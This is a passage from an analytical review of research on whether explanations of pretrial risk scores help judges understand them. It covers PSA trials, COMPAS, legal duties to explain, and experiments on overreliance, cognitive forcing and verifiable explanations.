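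Judges also had some reason to ignore the explanations. Chen and colleagues' theorem implies that an explanation derived only from the model adds nothing about the defendant beyond what the judge can learn from his file and the recommendation. A judge who asks why she should change her mind over something that didn't happen is making nearly the same point. But she overlooks that the explanation could help her decide how much weight to give the recommendation. If one fewer missed date would lower a defendant's recommendation from D to B, for example, she has good reason to look more closely at that date.

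No published study appears to have directly measured whether explanations give judges an unwarranted sense of understanding. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review covers how judges respond to algorithmic advice but does not discuss any tests of explanations on judges.

### How courts respond to scores

There is much more research on what happens when courts introduce risk scores than on what happens when they introduce explanations. This research can show how readily judges change their decisions in response to a tool, but not whether they understand the tool.

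In Dane County, Wisconsin, court officials received the PSA for a randomly chosen half of first hearings between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. A later trial randomly assigned defendants in four Utah counties. In both trials, judges chose between releasing defendants on their own promise and stricter options such as cash bail. The table compares the judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations in 1,891 Dane County cases (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*) and 9,855 Utah cases (Imai and colleagues).

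| Share of all cases | Dane, without PSA | Dane, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge was stricter | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

Seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement with its recommendations by about six percentage points in both Dane County and Utah. When judges disagreed with the recommendation, those in Dane County were usually more lenient and those in Utah were nearly always stricter. Utah judges who saw the PSA still imposed cash bail in about 72 percent of the cases in which it recommended release.

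Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing PSA scores did not significantly change how often Dane County judges misjudged who would miss court or get arrested again. The judges would have done worse by following every recommendation, mainly because they would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. They were therefore right to override some of the recommendations.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's final results. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, release without payment fell from 58 to 45 percent when officials saw the PSA. But in the trial as a whole, the rate of new criminal activity was 28 percent with the PSA and 27 percent without it, and missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly. Griffin and colleagues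 suspect that the PSA separated high and low risks poorly in this county and that bail itself deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would behave differently because of the bail decision. If that is correct, even a perfect understanding of the PSA could hardly have improved these outcomes.

The trial's design may also have hidden some of the effect. The same officials decided cases with and without the PSA, so they could have applied what they learned from the scored cases to the others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges to argue that the way experiments like this one present scores can influence how judges respond to them.

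Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depends on how bad a court thinks it is to impose unnecessary bail, and how bad it is to release someone whom police arrest again. Neither a score nor an explanation of the score can settle disagreements about that. Imai and colleagues calculated the results under many assumptions about these two harms. Judges who saw the PSA were less strict, so their decisions generally come out better the worse one considers cash bail to be. Under some other assumptions, judges did better without the PSA or the comparison was inconclusive.

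Studies without random assignment also suggest that judges use scores selectively. Yacoby and colleagues cite work by Stevenson and others in which judges often overrode recommendations to release, so courts detained more people than the tools' supporters had expected. They also cite Alex Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky as evidence that risk scores can widen racial disparities, because judges respond to them more harshly when the defendant is black. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac found that the influence of Virginia's risk tool on sentences declined over time, which is evidence against the fear that judges gradually stop thinking for themselves.

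Some judges know when to overrule a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2025) of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or violent charges, which the researchers found in the case files. Less successful judges tended to jail people with an address in another state, although this was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. Both groups had reasons beyond the score and probably found them convincing, so only a comparison with what defendants went on to do could show which judges had decided better.

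### Lay people judging reoffending

Experiments on lay people allow more control. Simple algorithmic advice has limited influence on lay people. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their predictions of reoffending in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the advice.

Explanations can sometimes help people use predictions of reoffending. In 2021, Xinru Wang and Ming Yin tested whether several kinds of explanation helped people understand a model, recognise its uncertainty and trust it appropriately, using predictions of reoffending and of forest types. Explanations of how much each feature contributed met more of these aims for reoffending, which people know something about, than for forests. That fits Chen and colleagues' argument that readers need knowledge of their own to benefit from an explanation. Counterfactual explanations did not seem to make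 people's trust more appropriate. Yacoby and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Jonathan Dodge and colleagues as evidence that the style of an explanation influences how fair people think a decision is. Such a change in perceived fairness is not a gain in understanding, since the model may be equally fair or unfair whatever the style of explanation.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, the parole experiment in which confidence did not change, aimed to make people's decisions fairer. Its 48 American participants judged made-up profiles based on COMPAS records, some without help, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart supposedly showing how biased the AI was against an ethnic group. The recommendations were right half the time, and the charts came from a random number generator.

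Participants correctly identified the amount of bias shown in the chart 65 percent of the time and the group disadvantaged by that bias 60 percent of the time. The paper calls this a high degree of understanding, which seems generous because the questions required only a basic reading of the chart, and participants had just watched a video about it. Their accuracy was close to 60 percent in all three conditions.

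The paper reports that the explanations made decisions much fairer than when people decided alone. One of its measures was the gap between each participant's accuracy for black and for white candidates, ignoring which was higher. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with explanations, and a gap of this kind shrinks as the number of decisions grows, just as short runs of coin tosses are more lopsided than long ones. The last column gives the gap we should expect from someone with no racial bias who is right 60 percent of the time:

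| Condition | Decisions | Average gap, in percentage points | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | about 27 |
| With recommendations | 16 | 16.7 | about 19 |
| With recommendations and explanations | 32 | 11.1 | about 14 |

Chance could account for all of the improvement on this measure. The researchers had concluded from an earlier simulation that the different numbers of decisions would not matter, but this calculation suggests that they do. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that explanations of bias make people fairer.

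### Legal duties to explain

Legislators have nonetheless treated explanations as a safeguard. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is broader than a list of feature scores, and it goes to the person affected, not the official who decided. Canada's Bill C-27, which lapsed in 2025, would have required organisations to give the "reasons or principal factors" behind an automated prediction.

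In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consider a COMPAS score even though the defendant could not examine its formula. The court ruled that the score could not be the deciding factor and required written warnings with it, including that the formula is proprietary and that scores describe groups of offenders, not individuals. These warnings don't help a judge determine whether the score is wrong about a particular defendant. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment, warning law students that explanations were only correlational did not stop them from trusting a bail model they would otherwise have rejected.

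Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that current methods often cannot provide what duties to explain lead people to expect. They criticise after-the-fact explanations, which Babic had already said give only ersatz understanding. They call these explanations "insincere-by-design" because they need not contain the real reason for a prediction. They conclude that people can't rely on them to decide what to do differently, officials can't use them to review the actual grounds for a decision, and nobody can base praise or blame on them. Nicholson Price, reviewing the article for Jotwell, gives the example of a prisoner who learns a plausible reason for being denied parole and may spend years working on the wrong thing if that reason isn't the real one.

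The point about blame applies especially to sentencing, where a judge must justify a punishment to the person receiving it. Babic and Cohen recommend interpretable models where people need to know the true reasons, and accept that this will sometimes reduce accuracy. Rudin's comparisons suggest that the loss is small for predictions from criminal records, which makes the proposal easier to adopt in court than in medical imaging, for example.

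Even accurate explanations may not give judges understanding, though. In Yacoby and colleagues' study, the counterfactual explanations described a simple, published model without error, and the judges still misread them. A law that guaranteed accurate explanations would answer Babic and Cohen's objection, but it would not ensure that anyone understood the explanations.

Such a law could still help the defendant, even if the judge learned nothing from the explanation. If the PSA report lists two recent missed court dates, his lawyer can check them and produce the letter from the hospital. In the Dane County trial, lawyers for both sides could see the report whenever the court official could. In Utah, judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing, so no defence lawyer was there to tell them why a defendant had missed court.

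## Ways to make understanding better founded

A court can try to prevent a false sense of understanding by acting before the judge reads an explanation, by changing what the explanation contains, or by acting after she has decided. Most tests of these remedies measured whether people followed wrong advice less often. Few measured whether people understood the model better, so a remedy may have succeeded only by making people more careful.

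### Thinking before reading

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty judgement. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions on 199 people recruited online. Participants identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but for a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

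The ordinary designs showed the suggestion and its explanation at once. In the forcing designs, people had to record their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

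Forced reflection reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong about a meal, people who had been forced to reflect still did far worse than people without AI. Their accuracy across all meals hardly changed, which suggests that they also rejected some good advice. The published averages imply that they were right about 67 percent of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the explanation at once. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the result does not show that recording one's own answer works better than waiting.

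People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to catch more of the AI's mistakes when using the systems they liked and trusted less. A court that chose a design by asking judges which they preferred might therefore reject the more effective one. The benefit was clearer for people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, they got the whole replacement right in 11 percent of cases with forced reflection and 2 percent without it. For everyone else, the figures were 6 and 3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse.

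Professionals may respond differently. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's estimates together with the X-ray, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds after seeing its estimates. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Diagnosing first took no extra time, but it did not make them more accurate. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, and those who saw its estimates from the start did marginally better than those who diagnosed first.

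Results from lay people are mixed too. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, studied online participants who used risk assessments. According to Fogliato and colleagues, those who made their own prediction first became slightly more accurate, but Fogliato and others found no difference in a similar experiment.

People who answer before seeing an AI's suggestion may still abandon a correct answer. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people made meal-planning decisions for diabetes, answering alone each time before seeing an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, they gave up 94 of their 203 correct answers. Some then had to consider reflective questions written by an AI, and others had to state their confidence. Neither step improved accuracy, though with only 18 people per design, the experiment could have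 been too small to detect a modest benefit.

If the judge already believes that missed court dates signal high risk, she will write that down as her early prediction, and the explanation will then seem to confirm it. The prediction would still be useful as a record of what she thought before the model could influence her. The job centre researchers had no such record.

### Wording and stated uncertainty

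The line on the judge's screen could instead read: "The model added 15 points because the file lists two missed court dates. It has no information about why he missed them." The first sentence describes the model's calculation, and the second shows what the judge would need to find out elsewhere.

None of the experiments described here compared such wording with an ordinary "because", and the indirect evidence is mixed. A general warning did not protect the law students who judged the bail model, but the chatbot that pointed out an explanation's particular limits helped people recognise them. A specific statement about the missing reasons may therefore work better than a general disclaimer.

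Wan and colleagues propose telling job counsellors how the model was trained and why it might associate college education with long-term unemployment. They did not test this. Training information describes the model, but a reason for the association would be a claim about the labour market, and without separate evidence it would only give the counsellor a second plausible story.

Developers can also show the model's confidence. One of the ordinary designs tested by Buçinca and colleagues displayed the AI's confidence next to low-confidence suggestions, but this did not significantly improve on the explanation alone. In the diabetes experiment, however, Chen and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence improved decisions.

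A risk score is already a probability, but a judge also needs the model's track record to know how far to trust it. Neither the score nor a list of features includes that record. Suppose two models each give a defendant a 40 percent chance of missing court. Of the past defendants who received that score from the first model, 40 percent missed court, compared with 25 percent for the second model.

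### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

Forcing people to reflect assumes that they would otherwise think too little. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain. Checking many explanations takes about as much work as doing the original task, so people skip them.

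The researchers tested this with mazes in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to pick the real exit out of four, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80 percent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where finding the exit unaided took the most work, but not in small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same route but were tedious to follow, and they helped no more than the answer alone. In a small exploratory test, the route changed colour after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong answer.

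People also followed fewer wrong answers from the AI when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. This is unsurprising, because if the AI is wrong one time in five, a perfect check is worth at most 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. A judge has far more at stake, but she also has many cases to get through, and checking one score leaves her less time to check others.

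Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography, the reader can quickly confirm the answer. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights a few words of praise, the reader may miss that the review ends by calling the film terrible.

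Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In five, people and AI together did better than either alone, and Fok and Weld judge that the explanations in those five allowed verification. In three more, the combination did better with or without explanations. The remaining 21 showed no such benefit, including all four tests on pretrial detention or reoffending. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing how each study had turned out.

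On this view, an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. A valid route through a maze proves that the AI picked the right exit, even if the AI picked it by some other method. The reader has good grounds for accepting the answer but has learned nothing about how the AI works. Readers who can check an answer themselves therefore do not need to understand the model to accept it.

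At a bail hearing, a judge cannot check a forecast of whether the defendant will miss court. The exit of the maze already exists, but the defendant has not yet appeared or stayed away, and nothing in his file settles which he will do. Even his later conduct would not show whether a 40 percent estimate was right, because an accurate estimate means that about four in ten such defendants miss court and the rest appear.

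The judge can still check the facts behind the forecast, such as the two missed court dates. But even if everything in the file is correct, the forecast remains as uncertain as before, and she should not treat the check as proof that the defendant will fail to appear in court.

### Different help for different tasks

The three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (April 2026) suggest that the best form of help depends on the task. In the first, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that affected the AI's answer.

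| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but they became more confident only when they read the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. Explanations also didn't help them spot the AI's mistakes. When students had initially disagreed with a wrong AI answer, they were right 34 percent of the time both before and after reading the explanation. When the AI contradicted them, the students who were least sure of their own answer switched to the AI's 82 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for those who were most sure.

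The second experiment gave 100 students harder puzzles and an AI that was right in six cases out of ten. People working alone got 24.6 percent right. With the AI's answer, they got between 53.5 and 60.5 percent right, whether or not they also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability the AI assigned to each option. People scored highest with the probabilities, which also seemed to help them correct the AI's mistakes. They corrected 37.5 percent of the mistakes with probabilities, compared with 16.2 percent with written explanations. But these differences could be due to chance, and the groups did not all get the same puzzles.

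Written explanations did much better in the third experiment, in which 80 students answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was again right 60 percent of the time:

| What students saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
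| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations improved both kinds of decision, and students who read them also gave the highest ratings of understanding. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can check each step of a written argument against the text. The researchers had also asked the model to comment on every answer option, which may have made the options easier to compare. For the puzzles, they had asked it only to justify its choice. Fok and Weld had similarly predicted that showing people the routes to all the exits of a maze would help them find the nearest one, while showing the route to only one exit would not.

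Probabilities likely failed on the LSAT because the language model often rated wrong answers as very probable. On the puzzles, the other model's probabilities were more informative. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5 percent if the AI's answer had counted whenever its first choice was more than 10 percentage points ahead of its second, and the student's answer had counted otherwise. The students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves were right 60.5 percent of the time.

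The participants were university students in groups of 20, and none answered the LSAT questions without help, so we can't tell how much the help improved their answers. Written explanations are also not the obvious choice for judges, because a bail file, though mostly text, doesn't contain the answer as an LSAT question does.

### Explaining only when trust is low

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, varied the explanation with each person's trust in the AI, because some people need help to doubt an AI and others need help to believe it. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants decided alone, saw the AI's advice, decided again and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

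Without explanations, doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise. Rejecting a correct output is called under-reliance.

In one version, people saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer only when their trust was below 5. At those moments, underreliance fell by 13 to 31 percent and accuracy rose by 10 to 19 percent, depending on the task. In another, people with trust above 8 saw reasons why the AI might be wrong. Overreliance fell by 10 to 23 percent and accuracy rose by 8 to 20 percent. Always showing supporting explanations worked less well and made the doctors less accurate.

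Some of the improvement may come from slowing people down, since a forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance among trusting lay participants. The comparisons across groups at moments of low or high trust are also less reliable than they look, because the explanations could have changed who felt trust and when.

More importantly, these explanations could not have helped anyone understand the AI. The researchers simulated the AI by drawing right and wrong answers at random with set odds. They then had GPT-4o, a language model, write a convincing case for whichever answer came up, even if it disagreed. The texts contained facts about science or medicine that a reader could weigh, but nothing about why the AI had given its answer, because that answer was random. People could decide better in this experiment and still have a false picture of the AI.

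The method would be hard to use in court because it relied on people reporting their trust after every case and learning the right answer immediately. When Srinivasan and Thomason estimated trust from behaviour instead, the estimates correlated with people's own ratings at about 0.5 at best. They warn that developers could use knowledge of a person's trust to manipulate her, and they recommend telling users about it. A judge could reasonably object to software that presented arguments for a risk score precisely when she doubted it.

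### Feedback on outcomes

Wan and colleagues suggest giving job counsellors the feedback they lacked, so they can see where they or the model went wrong. Other experiments suggest what such feedback could do. Seeing their test results led Chromik's crowd workers to lower their ratings of their own understanding. Chen and colleagues report that a running chart of the AI's and the user's past performance improved decisions in the diabetes experiment.

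Feedback does not fully solve the problem, since the doctors who accepted a quarter of the wrong diagnoses had learned the right answer after every case. In court, feedback would also be slower and less complete, because a defendant may miss a hearing months after the decision, and there is no outcome to report for people the judge detained.

Single outcomes can also mislead decision-makers. Fok and Weld give the example of two loan applicants with identical files, one who repays and one who defaults. It makes no sense to say that following the same advice was right in one case and wrong in the other. They recommend asking whether, at the time, the adviser could be expected to do better than the decision-maker. A judge would therefore get feedback on groups of similar defendants rather than a message each time someone fails to appear in court.

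### Auditing confidence as well as accuracy

In the first puzzle experiment, explanations raised users' confidence even though their accuracy fell by one point. The added confidence had no basis, but only a comparison of the two measures shows this. An auditor who checked accuracy alone would have found almost nothing wrong with the explanations, and someone surveying users might have counted their higher confidence as a success.

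A court could make the same comparison by asking judges how likely each released defendant is to return. In this invented example, judges saw explanations in a randomly chosen half of cases:

| 400 released defendants in each half | Score only | Score with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' average estimate that the defendant would return | 80% | 88% |
| Defendants who returned | 78% | 78% |

The explanation raised confidence by eight points without improving the outcome. With 400 cases in each half, chance would typically move each return rate by about two points, so the ten-point gap in the second column would be hard to attribute to chance. One judge might need years to collect that many cases, so a court would probably have to combine cases from several judges. It would also have to check that explanations had not changed which defendants the judges released.

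Averages can hide the cases that matter most, as they did for college graduates in the job centres. An audit should therefore break results down by which features were shown and by whether the explanation matched the judge's earlier prediction.

Besides data collection, such audits would require judges to put a number on their confidence in every case. Some may resist this because it would create a record that a defence lawyer could later use to challenge their decisions.

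### Who has tested what

Few of these remedies have been tried by people doing their own jobs:

| Remedy | Professionals | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | 19 veterinary radiologists | Yes |
| Waiting, or having to ask for advice | No | Yes |
| Stating the AI's confidence | No | Yes |
| Making answers easier to check | No | Yes |
| A chatbot that points out an explanation's limits | No | Yes |
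| Adapting explanations to trust | Doctors, 20 per group | Yes |
| A chart of past performance | No | Yes |

The doctors came from an online platform, and Srinivasan and Thomason discarded those who scored close to chance because they might have invented their qualifications. None of these tests involved judges. Judges do already use one readable model, the PSA, every day, but no trial described here compared it with an opaque tool.

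Results from lay people may not apply to judges. After answering on their own, the participants in the diabetes experiment gave up almost half of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, whereas the radiologists rarely revised a diagnosis. If judges are like the radiologists, asking them to decide before seeing a score could protect them from a bad score but also stop them from learning from a good one.
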